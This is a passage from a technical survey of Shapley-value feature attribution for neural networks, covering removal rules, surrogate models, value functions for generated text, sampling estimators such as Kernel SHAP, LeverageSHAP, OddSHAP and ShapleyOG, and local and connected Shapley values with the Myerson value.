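Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline. They prove that Shapley values computed this way are the only scores that satisfy symmetry and linearity, give zero to features the model does not use, and meet two further conditions. Changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change the scores. If the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must never lower its score. A baseline can also suit the explanation to its audience. For a rejected loan applicant, a baseline with the same age gives age a score of zero, so the explanation focuses on things the applicant can change. They concede that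 a single baseline, too, can create unrealistic inputs, such as mixtures of black pixels and real ones.

Both sides accept the calculations. In the census example, a score of zero for sex describes the program fairly but is misleading about how it treats people. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the application. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for debugging a model and conditional values for finding what information its predictions depend on. In one of their examples, a model predicts mortality without using body mass index, but conditional removal still gave the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Kumar and colleagues reject both options, arguing that the Shapley game fits the purposes people have for it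 only in narrow settings.

Both options have serious drawbacks for images. Marginal removal produces unrealistic pictures. Conditional removal avoids this but makes it harder to detect when a network relies on the background. If most training photographs of open water contain a boat, then patches of water raise the conditional expectation of the network's "boat" score, even if the network uses only the hull.

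### Rules for text and images

In practice, people rarely start from one of the three definitions. They pick a convenient way to blank out part of the input, and this choice implies a definition:

| Rule | What the network receives | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a word | a shorter text | none of the three |
| Padding symbol or mask token | a fixed symbol in the word's place | single baseline |
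| Black, grey or average-coloured fill | a fixed colour in the region | single baseline |
| Blurring | a smoothed copy of the region | a baseline that varies with the image |
| Patch from another image | real but unrelated content | marginal |
| Generated fill | content that fits the surroundings | conditional |
| Attention masking | the kept tokens only | conditional, if training included masking |

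Deleting a word can leave a fluent phrase, as when "not very good" becomes "not good", but it also moves the remaining words together. Replacing the word with a mask token keeps the others in place. Models such as BERT, which were trained to predict masked words, have at least processed this token in training, whereas many classifiers were never trained on sentences made mostly of padding.

Fixed colours have a different weakness. A pixel that matches the baseline scores zero, so the black pixels of a black cat receive no attribution against a black baseline. Generated fill avoids this, but it may replace a dog's ear with another dog's ear, so that removing the ear has almost no effect. The conditional definition requires this result when the rest of the dog makes the ear predictable.

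Attention masking is possible in transformers because, in each layer, every token collects information from all the tokens through a weighted average. A function called softmax turns raw scores into the weights, which sum to 1. Covert and colleagues replace the raw scores of missing patches with a large negative number before this step, so the missing patches get zero weight and the remaining weights still sum to 1. Doing this in every layer keeps information from the missing patches out of the prediction. In the usual design, where the prediction is read from one extra token, the output is identical to running the network on the kept patches alone. A standard convolutional network can't do this because its filters need a value at every position.

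Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind. They describe each method by five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. They propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report these choices along with their scores. The survey organises older arguments and does not test removal rules against each other. Its literature search ended in April 2025.

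### Vision transformers with missing patches

Covert and colleagues directly tested several rules for removing patches, using vision transformers trained on three datasets: ImageNette (photographs in ten classes), MURA (X-rays of bones and joints, labelled normal or abnormal) and Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds). They removed random patches and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved from those for the full image, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

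They tried five ways to remove patches without further training the networks: attention masking before the softmax, attention masking after it, setting patches to zero, setting the patches' internal representations to zero, and substituting random patches from the dataset. They also fine-tuned the networks on images with random patches missing, once with attention masking and once with zeroed patches.

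Most of the rules worked well while fewer than 25 percent of the patches were missing, especially on ImageNette, where the objects are large. As more patches were removed, the networks without fine-tuning gave predictions that differed more from their full-image predictions. The two fine-tuned versions did best however many patches were missing, and they performed about equally well, so training on incomplete images mattered more than whether the missing patches were masked or zeroed.

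The 25 percent limit is a serious problem for Shapley values, which give each coalition size the same total weight. With 196 patches, three-quarters of that weight falls on coalitions with more than a quarter of the image missing. Occlusion removes only one patch at a time, so it stays within the limit. Frye and colleagues saw a related effect on handwritten digits. Under marginal removal, the scores came mainly from very large coalitions, because the network could still make sensible predictions only when few pixels were replaced.

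The fine-tuned networks had an advantage in this comparison because their training minimised the same divergence that the experiment measured. The divergence is still a meaningful measure, because Covert and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, its average measures the distance between a network's output for the kept patches and the conditional expectation. The experiment therefore shows which rules come close to conditional removal, though a supporter of marginal removal would not accept that as the goal.

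### Explaining a surrogate instead of the model

Covert and colleagues call the fine-tuned network a surrogate, a term they take from Frye and colleagues. They repeatedly hide a random set of patches and train the surrogate to match the original network's prediction on the complete image. Many complete images can share the same visible patches, but the surrogate can make only one prediction for all of them. The best single prediction is the average of the original network's predictions over those images, which is the conditional expectation.

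Frye and colleagues compared a surrogate with a generative model that fills in the missing pixels. On handwritten digits, the mean squared error between the original network's output for the full image and the estimate from a partial one was 0.0448 for marginal removal, 0.0257 for the generative model and 0.0121 for the surrogate. The error cannot reach zero because the visible pixels do not fully determine the hidden ones. On a small survey dataset about drug use, where they could calculate the lowest possible error, the surrogate's error was 0.0441 and the minimum was 0.0436. The surrogate needed about a tenth as many model runs as the generative model.

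However, the scores now describe the surrogate rather than the original network. They add up to the surrogate's output for the full image minus its output for an empty one. Training keeps the surrogate's outputs close to the original's but doesn't guarantee that they are equal, so the scores may not sum exactly to the prediction that the user wanted explained.

The surrogate also treats correlated features the way the conditional rule does. In the example with two equal features, a surrogate that receives only x₂ = 1 learns to output 1, because the original model's output was 1 in every such case. The explanation therefore gives credit to x₂, which the original model never uses. The ideal surrogate depends only on the original network's predictions for real data, so the explanation won't show any odd behaviour on unusual inputs. A developer looking for such behaviour would do better to test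 the original network.

A surrogate's quality is also hard to check. Chen and colleagues point out that the true conditional expectations are unknown outside very simple cases, so one can tell which of two surrogates has the smaller error but not how far either is from the target. Training the original network with random masking from the start makes a separate surrogate unnecessary, and Covert and colleagues obtained similar results with a classifier trained this way. Only people who train the network themselves can do this.

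### A value function for generated text

A language model that writes a reply does not produce a single number, so the analyst has to choose one before there is any game to play. The features are usually the words of the prompt. One option is to generate a reply y to the full prompt, keep it fixed, and measure how probable the model finds it when only part of the prompt remains:

$$v(S)=\log P(y\mid x_S)=\sum_{t}\log P\bigl(y_t\mid x_S,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\bigr)$$

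Here yₜ is the t-th token of the reply. The model generates no new text, so one run per coalition is enough and repeating it gives the same result. Because the total is a sum over the reply's tokens, each prompt word's score also splits exactly into its contributions to each reply token. However, the total depends on the reply's wording. If the original reply was "The capital is Paris" and the shortened prompt makes "It's Paris" more likely, the original reply's log-probability falls even though the answer is the same.

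The alternative is to let the model write a new reply for each shortened prompt and measure how similar it is to the original reply. *TokenSHAP* (2024) takes this approach and samples coalitions to limit the number of replies. A suitable similarity measure can treat two wordings of the same answer as equivalent, but the scores then depend on that measure as well as on the model. They also do not distinguish between a wrong answer, a refusal and a change of subject, any of which could lower the similarity. *TokenSHAP* reports better agreement with human judgements than existing methods, and lists more sophisticated value functions as future work.

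Generating new replies also adds noise, because language models usually choose each token at random from the likely ones. The same shortened prompt can therefore produce different replies and different values of v(S). Suppose the prompt has three words and the similarity for each of the eight coalitions carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each exact Shapley value then has a standard deviation of about 0.075, so a score of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Averaging 100 replies per coalition would cut this standard deviation to a tenth, but would require 800 replies for a three-word prompt. Always choosing the most likely token removes the randomness, but a small change in the prompt can still alter an early word of the reply and make the rest very different.

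## Estimating Shapley values from a limited number of model runs

Explaining one prediction may involve running the model on only a few thousand of the 2ᵈ coalitions, so an estimator needs a rule for selecting coalitions and a way to compute scores from the model's outputs. The estimators in this section need only those outputs, so they work with any network and any removal rule.

### Permutation sampling

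The simplest approach is to average over a random sample of the orders instead of all of them:

1. Run the model with no features and with all of them.
2. Draw a random order of the d features.
3. Add the features one at a time in that order, run the model after each addition, and record the change in output as that feature's marginal contribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for m orders and average each feature's recorded changes.

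Each order takes d − 1 new runs, so 100 orders of 196 patches take about 19,500. The scores are correct on average, and they always sum to v(N) − v(∅) because the changes within each order do. Chen and colleagues note that going through a whole order takes half as many runs as sampling each feature separately, because each run is used in two consecutive marginal contributions.

Each score is an average of m independent draws, so its standard error is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the feature's marginal contributions over all orders. In "not very good", the contribution of "not" is 0 in half the orders and −4 in the other half, so σ is 2. The standard error is 0.2 after 100 orders and 0.1 after 400. Each further decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many runs.

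For "very", σ is only 0.5, so the same accuracy takes a sixteenth as many orders. Sampling each feature separately allows more runs for the features with the largest σ. When Chen and colleagues compared estimators on boosted tree models, this kind of adaptive allocation did best on a dataset with 280 features but not on those with 10 or 79. They suspected that large datasets contain many features with almost no effect, which need few runs. Adding 100 useless features to the smallest dataset slowed the adaptive methods least, which supported this explanation.

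An improvement that takes less computation is to use each sampled order backwards as well. The order "not, very, good" gives contributions of 0, 0 and −1, and its reverse gives the same words −4, +1 and +2. The averages are −2, +0.5 and +0.5, which are the exact Shapley values. The other two pairs of orders give the same result. Across an order and its reverse, each word in any pair comes before the other once, so an interaction between the two is split equally, as the Shapley value requires. Interactions among three or more features are split less evenly, but Chen and colleagues cite evidence that reversal converges nearly as fast as much more complicated schemes.

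### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with the SHAP framework, finds all the scores at once by fitting the additive explanation model to the outputs. The scores minimise a weighted sum of squared errors over every coalition except the empty and the full one:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<d}\pi(S)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

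$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The weight π(S) is the Shapley kernel, which replaces LIME's heuristic weights. It is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the constraint makes the fit match those two outputs exactly. For 16 features, a coalition of one feature has about 3,400 times the weight of a coalition of eight.

With three words, all six remaining coalitions have a weight of 1/3, so this is ordinary least squares. Write a, b and c for the scores of "not", "very" and "good", which must sum to −1. The fitted output for "very good" is b + c, which equals −1 − a, and the actual output is 3, so the error is a + 4. Treating the other coalitions the same way gives the total squared error:

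$$a^2+(a+4)^2+b^2+(b-1)^2+(c-2)^2+(c+1)^2$$

Each score appears in two squares, one from the word alone and one from the other two words together. Their sum is smallest when the score is halfway between the value that makes the first square zero and the value that makes the second zero, so a = −2, b = 0.5 and c = 0.5. These scores already sum to −1, and they are the Shapley values.

The general proof compares the scores of two features. The kernel depends only on a coalition's size, so any two features appear together with the same total weight. Setting the derivatives to zero then gives

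$$\phi_i=C+\frac{d}{d-1}\sum_{S\ni i,\;S\neq N}\pi(S)\,v(S)$$

where C is the same for every feature and makes the scores sum to the required total. In the example, each sum is half the combined output of the coalitions that contain the word, excluding the full phrase. This gives −1 for "not" and 1.5 for each of the others. The total is 2 and should be −1, so subtracting 1 from each gives −2, 0.5 and 0.5 again.

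When one feature's score is subtracted from another's, C and every coalition containing both features cancel, leaving

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

The subset form of the Shapley value gives the same difference for every pair of features. Both sets of scores also have the same total, so they are equal.

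The full regression still needs all 2ᵈ outputs. Kernel SHAP reduces the number of runs by drawing coalitions at random, with probability proportional to π(S), and fitting the regression only to those. Each run then helps estimate every score, whereas in permutation sampling each run is used in only two marginal contributions. Lundberg and Lee found that, on decision trees with 10 and 100 input features, Kernel SHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer runs than sampling each feature separately.

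### Paired sampling and the odd part

With the exact scores, the additive model has the same error on complementary coalitions of words from "not very good". The actual output is 2 above the fitted output for both "not" and "very good", 1.5 above it for both "good" and "not very", and 0.5 below it for both "very" and "not good".

This is a problem if the sample includes only one side of each pair. Suppose the budget covers just "not" and "good", besides the empty and full inputs. Scores of 0 for "not", 2 for "good" and −3 for "very" fit all four outputs perfectly but are badly wrong. Adding the complements, "very good" and "not very", makes the regression balance the errors and return the exact scores. Paired sampling runs the model on the complement of every sampled coalition. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) found that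 pairing reduced the squared error by a factor of about four or more at every budget they tried in experiments on tree models.

The explanation comes from splitting v into an odd part, which changes sign when the coalition is replaced by its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. Write Sᶜ for the complement of S:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}$$

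| S | Complement | v(S) | v(Sᶜ) | Odd part at S | Even part at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | not very good | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| not | very good | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| very | not good | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| good | not very | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Shapley values depend only on the odd part of the value function v. In the subset form, the output of a coalition containing feature i has a positive weight, and the output of its complement has a negative weight of the same size. Each score is therefore a weighted sum of differences v(S) − v(Sᶜ), and adding the same amount to both outputs in a pair doesn't change it. For "not", the sum is (0 − 3)/3 + (0 − 2)/6 + (−2 − 0)/6 + (−1 − 0)/3 = −2.

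In this example, the odd part is exactly additive. It is 0.5 with no words, adding "not" lowers it by 2, and adding either of the other words raises it by 0.5. All of the regression's error comes from the even part, which does not affect the scores.

Earlier researchers had noticed that only the odd part affects the Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to prove why pairing works. With paired samples, the regression fits the odd and even parts independently. An additive model fitted to paired samples therefore gives exact Shapley values when no interaction involves more than two features and there are enough pairs to determine the values.

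Pairing is not guaranteed to help, because m runs give only m/2 independent observations of the odd part. But in experiments by Fumagalli and colleagues, paired samples were more accurate than unpaired ones on every dataset.

### Better samples and richer stand-ins

LeverageSHAP, the estimator that Musco and Witter propose, keeps Kernel SHAP's additive model but samples coalitions by their leverage scores, which measure how much influence each observation can have on a regression. Musco and Witter prove that a coalition's leverage score in this regression is one divided by the number of coalitions of its size. The algorithm therefore picks a size from 1 to d − 1 uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. Kernel SHAP samples very small and very large coalitions much more often. With 196 patches, about 17 percent of its samples would contain a single patch or all but one, compared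 with 1 percent for LeverageSHAP.

Musco and Witter show that a number of runs proportional to d log d brings the regression's squared error close to its minimum, for a fixed accuracy and probability of success. Their bound on the error in the scores also depends on how well an additive model can fit v, so the bound is weaker when features interact strongly. On eight tabular datasets, LeverageSHAP had about half the error of the optimised Kernel SHAP in the standard SHAP software. With ten runs per feature on Adult, a dataset of census records, the mean squared error relative to the size of the scores was 0.060 for plain Kernel SHAP, 0.010 for the optimised version and 0.004 for LeverageSHAP.

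Other estimators fit a more flexible model to v in place of the additive one and calculate that model's Shapley values. The fitted model only has to predict how the one output being explained changes as features are removed, unlike the surrogate networks that learn to handle missing patches across a whole dataset.

PolySHAP adds interaction terms to the regression and divides each fitted interaction equally among its members, as in the Harsanyi form of the Shapley value. If it could use every coalition, the fitted polynomial would have the same Shapley values as v whichever interactions it included. This is because a least-squares fit is a projection, and projecting v onto the larger family of models first does not change its projection onto the additive ones. With a limited sample, the extra terms capture variation that would be noise in an additive fit.

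The drawback is the number of terms, because an image of 196 patches has about 1.2 million possible three-patch interactions and regression time grows with the square of the number of terms. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, with paired sampling, adding all the two-feature terms to an additive model does not change the scores, so the first useful addition is the much larger set of three-feature terms.

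RegressionMSR uses gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Exact Shapley values for trees are quick to compute, but the trees may not match v even with unlimited runs. RegressionMSR therefore adds a correction estimated from the trees' remaining errors, so its scores become exact as the budget grows to include every coalition.

Fourier methods describe v with terms of the form

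$$\chi_T(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$$

Each term corresponds to a group of features T and equals +1 when S contains an even number of the group's members and −1 when it contains an odd number. Taking the complement of S reverses the sign only if the group has an odd number of members, so the odd part consists of the terms for these groups. Each member of an odd group receives an equal share of −2 times the group's coefficient. For "not very good", the odd part has a coefficient of 1 for "not" and −0.25 for each of the other words, which gives scores of −2 for "not" and 0.5 for each of the others.

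These methods rely on sparsity, meaning that a few terms can approximate v well. SPEX searches for the large terms directly, while ProxySPEX first fits boosted trees to the outputs and then extracts the largest terms from the trees. Several of OddSHAP's developers helped design both methods for large language models, where there are far too many possible interactions among the parts of an input to test each one. Finding interactions is a broader task than estimating Shapley values, because terms for groups with an even number of parts can matter to a reader but do not affect the Shapley values.

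OddSHAP combines these ideas by running the model on pairs of complementary coalitions, fitting boosted trees, and using ProxySPEX to select the odd-sized feature groups with the largest coefficients. It then discards the trees and fits a new regression to the odd part, using only the single features and the selected groups. Fumagalli and colleagues allow one term for every ten runs, so a 16-feature image with 1,705 runs gets 16 single-feature terms and 155 interactions. With fewer than ten runs per feature, OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of the trees instead.

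### Accuracy at about 100 runs per feature

Fumagalli and colleagues tested the estimators on eight models, explaining 30 predictions from each. Two were deep networks. DistilBERT, a small language model, classified the sentiment of 14-token film review excerpts, and ViT16, a vision transformer, classified photographs cut into 4 × 4 blocks. The other six were boosted trees with between 15 and 101 features. The table gives each estimator's mean squared error on the two networks, in units of 10⁻⁵, and its average rank over the eight models.

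| Estimator | DistilBERT | ViT16 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 | 5.62 |
| LeverageSHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| PolySHAP, up to three features | 8.0 | 3.8 | 3.25 (four models only) |
| Boosted trees without correction | 36 | 4.6 | 5.00 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 1.50 |

OddSHAP has the best average rank, but RegressionMSR has a slightly lower mean error on both deep networks. On DistilBERT, a typical error, in the units of the model's output, is about 0.006 for RegressionMSR, 0.007 for OddSHAP and 0.025 for permutation sampling. On ViT16, the median errors are almost equal, with OddSHAP's slightly lower. The correction in RegressionMSR matters much more than the choice between these two methods, as it reduces the trees' error on DistilBERT by a factor of more than ten.

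OddSHAP leads on average because of its results on the tree models, which make up six of the eight tests. Those results may not carry over to deep networks. Fumagalli and colleagues also tested FFD-RD, a method that assumes no interaction involves five or more features. It beat OddSHAP on four of the tree models, but on DistilBERT its mean squared error was 160 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice that of permutation sampling. Using SPEX, the researchers found that interactions involving more than five features were negligible in the tree models but substantial in both deep networks.

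### Choosing coalitions as the results come in

All the estimators in the table decide how to sample coalitions before seeing any outputs, and they treat all features alike. This wastes runs if most features have little effect. ShaplEIG instead chooses each coalition based on earlier results. It approximates the model being explained with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every coalition a predicted output and an uncertainty. Coalitions that differ in only a few features receive similar predictions, and the Gaussian process learns from the outputs how much each feature matters to that similarity. For example, if removing "very" rarely changed the output, two coalitions that differed only in "very" would count as near duplicates, and running both would add little information.

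Shapley values are weighted sums of model outputs, so uncertainty about the outputs determines uncertainty about the Shapley values. At each step, ShaplEIG runs the model on the coalition expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. Refitting the Gaussian process after every run is slow. For a tree model with 101 features, ShaplEIG took 18 hours to process 2,048 runs, not counting the time for the runs themselves.

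*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) reduced this overhead to less than a minute. It runs coalitions in complementary pairs and models only the odd part, which halves the data in the Gaussian process. It refits the Gaussian process only when the number of runs reaches a power of two, and uses faster formulas for the uncertainties. Across 15 test models, it was 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, with about the same accuracy on average.

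ShapleyOG was also more accurate than the non-adaptive estimators on most of these models. Its average rank among seven estimators was between 1.3 and 1.5 at every budget from 256 to 8,192 runs, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for OddSHAP. Its results on deep networks were more mixed: it ranked first almost every time on a ResNet-18 image classifier with 14 regions, but on a 14-token sentiment task its average rank was 2.9 with 256 runs and 1.7 with 8,192. Rundel and colleagues do not know what makes some small problems harder for it.

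The extra computation is worthwhile when it takes less time than the runs it saves. ShapleyOG needed up to about half as many runs as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. Suppose it uses 1,024 runs where OddSHAP would need 2,048. At 0.1 seconds per run, this saves about 100 seconds, while the extra computation takes less than a minute. At 0.01 seconds per run, it saves only about ten seconds, and OddSHAP is likely to finish first. In the measurements, ShapleyOG likewise had lower error for the same total time when a run took 0.1 seconds or more, while OddSHAP was faster at 0.01 seconds. The extra computation grows with the number of runs and takes about 15 minutes at 8,192 runs on the larger problems.

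These timings assume that each run takes a fixed time, but a graphics processor can handle many masked inputs at once, which reduces the time per input. This favours methods that choose all their coalitions in advance. ShapleyOG could probably recover some of the advantage by selecting a batch of pairs before running any of them, because the outputs influence its choices only when it refits the Gaussian process.

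### From 16 features to 196

The text and image problems in both benchmarks have only 14 to 16 features. Researchers can therefore run all 16,384 or 65,536 coalitions to measure the error exactly, but a user could run them all too. At 0.1 seconds per run, the complete calculation takes 27 minutes for 14 features and under two hours for 16. The largest budget in the ShapleyOG experiments, 8,192 runs, covers half of the coalitions of 14 tokens.

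A typical vision transformer has 196 patches, so 100 runs per feature would be 19,600 runs, and nobody can compute the exact scores to check the result. Kernel SHAP needed more than 500 samples per patch to converge on a full vision transformer, which suggests that 100 may be too few for a simple estimator. It is an open question whether OddSHAP, RegressionMSR or ShapleyOG would need far fewer.

The tests on tabular data do not settle the question. They include models with up to 111 features, and Rundel and colleagues ran ShapleyOG on one with 1,024, so the algorithms can handle inputs of this size. But the large models in the OddSHAP benchmark are all boosted trees, which have few high-order interactions. Splitting the input into smaller features may also make a deep network's interactions more complex. If a classifier recognises a dog's ear only when most of the ear is visible, the effect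 may come from one block in a 4 × 4 grid but from an interaction among many patches in a 14 × 14 grid. The same could happen when a fact in a long prompt is spread over several tokens. A stand-in that models only a few small interactions could miss such effects.

When exact scores are unavailable, the practical check is to repeat the estimate with different random coalitions and see how much the scores change. Chen and colleagues describe methods that automate this by stopping when the estimated variance falls below a threshold. Repetition reveals random error but not bias. For instance, boosted trees without a correction could miss the same interaction every time and give scores that agree closely but are wrong.

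## Shortcuts for sequences and grids: local and connected Shapley values

Kernel SHAP and the other sampling estimators ignore the order of the features, so they treat two neighbouring words the same way as two words at opposite ends of a review. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, by Chen, Song and colleagues, uses the layout of the input to reduce the number of model runs. It assumes that features interact weakly if they are far apart or unconnected, so it can skip most coalitions. The number of runs then grows only linearly with the number of features, and no random sampling is necessary.

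### Coalitions within a neighbourhood

The methods need a graph, a set of points joined by links, to define which features are close. In a text, each word is linked to the words just before and after it. In an image, each pixel is linked to the pixels directly above, below, left and right of it. The distance between two features is the number of links on the shortest path between them, and the k-neighbourhood N_k(i) contains every feature within distance k of feature i. For a text, N_k(i) is word i and the k words on each side, or fewer near the ends.

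L-Shapley, where L stands for "local", gives feature i the Shapley value it would have if its neighbourhood were the whole input:

$$\hat\phi_i^{\,k}=\frac{1}{|N_k(i)|}\sum_{\substack{T\subseteq N_k(i)\\ T\ni i}}\binom{|N_k(i)|-1}{|T|-1}^{-1}\bigl[v(T)-v(T\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

A neighbourhood of 2k + 1 words has 2^(2k+1) coalitions. Half of them leave out the rightmost word, so they also lie in the previous word's neighbourhood, and their outputs are already known. That leaves 2^(2k) new runs per word, or 2^(2k)d in total. With k = 1, a film review of 326 words takes about 1,300 runs.

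In "not very good" with k = 1, the neighbourhood of "not" contains only "not" and "very". The output is 0 for every combination of these two words, so "not" scores 0. "Very" is in the middle, so its neighbourhood is the whole phrase and its score of +0.5 is exact. "Good" adds 2 on its own and 3 after "very", so it scores the average, 2.5. The scores don't reflect the negation, and they sum to 3 instead of −1.

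The interaction form of the Shapley value gives the exact size of the error, for any value function:

$$\phi_i-\hat\phi_i^{\,k}=\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\ T\not\subseteq N_k(i)}}\frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

L-Shapley omits feature i's share of every interaction that involves features outside i's neighbourhood. Here the only such interaction is the −4 between "not" and "good", so both scores are 2 too high. A user can check for this problem by comparing the sum of the scores with v(N) − v(∅), which takes at most two extra model runs. A large gap means the neighbourhoods are too small, but a small gap proves little because errors of opposite sign can cancel.

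### Connected coalitions and the Myerson value

Enlarging the neighbourhood quickly increases the computation needed and produces strange inputs. Take a review that begins "It is not heartwarming or entertaining". With k = 2, L-Shapley runs the model on "It not heartwarming", which hardly ever occurs in real text. Chen, Song and colleagues suggest that "not" contributes about as much to this phrase as to "not heartwarming". Their second method, C-Shapley (for "connected"), therefore scores a feature using only the connected coalitions in its neighbourhood. In text, these are unbroken stretches of words, or n-grams.

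A word in a long text belongs to (k + 1)² stretches within its neighbourhood, because there are k + 1 possible places for each end. Many stretches serve several words, but the runs with the scored word cut out of the middle cannot be shared, so the total is still about (k + 1)² runs per word:

| k | Words in the neighbourhood | L-Shapley runs per word | C-Shapley runs per word |
|---|---|---|---|
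| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 16 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 256 | 25 |
| 8 | 17 | 65,536 | 81 |

C-Shapley takes its weights from the Myerson value, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1977 for games where players can cooperate only through links. *Algorithms for the Shapley and Myerson Values in Graph-restricted Games* (Skibski, Michalak and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the Shapley value of a modified game in which a disconnected coalition is worth the sum of what its connected pieces are worth separately.

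In the three-word example, the only disconnected coalition is "not good", because it leaves out "very". Its value changes from −2 to the sum of the values for "not" and "good", which is 0 + 2 = 2. The Shapley values of the modified game are −4/3 for "not", −5/6 for "very" and 7/6 for "good". They sum to −1, the value of the full phrase, which is unchanged because the phrase is connected.

"Very" now has a negative score, although it never lowers the classifier's output. In the modified game, "not" can affect "good" only when "very" connects them. The interaction of −4 is therefore split equally among all three words, which changes the score of "very" from 0.5 to 0.5 − 4/3 = −5/6.

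This follows from the defining property of the Myerson value, which, according to Skibski and colleagues, is the only efficient division that rewards two linked players equally for the link between them. If we cut the link between "not" and "very", both scores rise by 4/3. This rule seems fair when a broker brings two traders together, but it poorly describes a classifier in which "not" can reverse "good" on its own.

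### The weight of a connected block

To write the Myerson value as a sum over connected blocks, we need a weight for each block. Add the features in a random order and stop when feature i arrives. Let U be the connected block that contains i at that moment, and let b be the number of features outside U that have a link to it. The block is exactly U if its other |U| − 1 members came before i and all b neighbours are still to come. The positions of the remaining features don't matter, because none of them touches the block. Of the (|U| + b)! possible orders of the members and neighbours, (|U| − 1)! b! meet the condition, so the weight is

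$$w(U)=\frac{(|U|-1)!\;b!}{(|U|+b)!}$$

and the Myerson value of feature i is

$$M_i=\sum_{\substack{U\ni i\\ U\text{ connected}}}w(U)\Bigl[v(U)-\sum_{K}v(K)\Bigr]$$

where K runs over the connected pieces that remain when i leaves U. For "not", the blocks are "not", "not very" and the full phrase, with weights 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. The changes in output are 0, 0 and −4, which gives −4/3 as before.

Chen, Song and colleagues print a simpler formula for C-Shapley, where C_k(i) is the set of connected blocks in the neighbourhood that contain i:

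$$\tilde\phi_i^{\,k}=\sum_{U\in C_k(i)}\frac{2}{(|U|+2)(|U|+1)|U|}\bigl[v(U)-v(U\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

This weight is the special case b = 2, which is correct for a stretch of text with a word on either side. A stretch at the beginning or end of the text has only one neighbour, so its weight should be 1/(|U|(|U| + 1)), and the weight of the whole text should be 1/|U|. The proof in the paper's appendix leaves out two neighbours for every stretch, wherever it lies.

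The difference is large at the ends of a text. Suppose a word raises the output by 1 whatever other words are present. If k covers the whole of a very long text, the printed weights add up to about 1 for a word in the middle but only about 1/2 for the first word, so the first word's score is about half what it should be.

A small k causes a similar error everywhere, because the neighbourhood has edges. With k = 1, a word in the middle belongs to four blocks, with printed weights of 1/3, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/30. These add up to 8/15, so a word that always adds 1 scores 0.53. Counting only the neighbours inside N_k(i) changes the weights to 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1. If all words had constant effects, the error would shrink every score away from the ends by the same factor, so the ranking would mostly stay the same.

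On a grid, most blocks have more than two neighbours. Away from the border, a single pixel has four, so its weight should be 1/5 instead of the 1/3 given by the printed formula. A 2 × 2 square has eight, so its weight should be 1/1,980 instead of 1/60.

C-Shapley also differs from the Myerson value in how it handles a broken remainder. When the scored word lies inside a block, C-Shapley runs the model on the words to its left and right together, while the Myerson value adds up the outputs for the two sides. The results agree if the outputs of disconnected pieces always add up, and Chen, Song and colleagues assume this when they identify C-Shapley with the Myerson value. The assumption fails for "not good", where the classifier's actual output is −2 and the sum is 2. The table compares the methods on the full phrase, using k = 2 for C-Shapley so that every neighbourhood covers all three words:

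| Method | not | very | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| L-Shapley, k = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Myerson value | −1.33 | −0.83 | 1.17 | −1 |
| C-Shapley, weights that count neighbours | −1.33 | 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.33 |
| C-Shapley, printed weights | −0.13 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

With the corrected weights, C-Shapley gives "very" a positive score again but no longer satisfies efficiency. It almost misses the negation with the printed weights, which give the full phrase a weight of 1/30 instead of 1/3.

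The exact Myerson value is practical to compute on a line, which has only d(d + 1)/2 connected blocks, or about 53,000 for a text of 326 words. A grid is much harder because it has far more connected coalitions. Suppose a coalition in a 14 × 14 grid of image patches contains every other row, plus the patches needed to join those rows down one side. It has 104 patches, and each of the other 92 touches one of its rows. Adding any selection of those 92 keeps the coalition connected, so the grid has at least 2⁹², or about 5 × 10²⁷, connected coalitions. *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020) uses sampling because the best exact algorithm visits every connected coalition. In tests by Skibski and colleagues, just listing the connected coalitions of a 30-node network took 67 seconds on average.

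### Regression on n-grams and square patches

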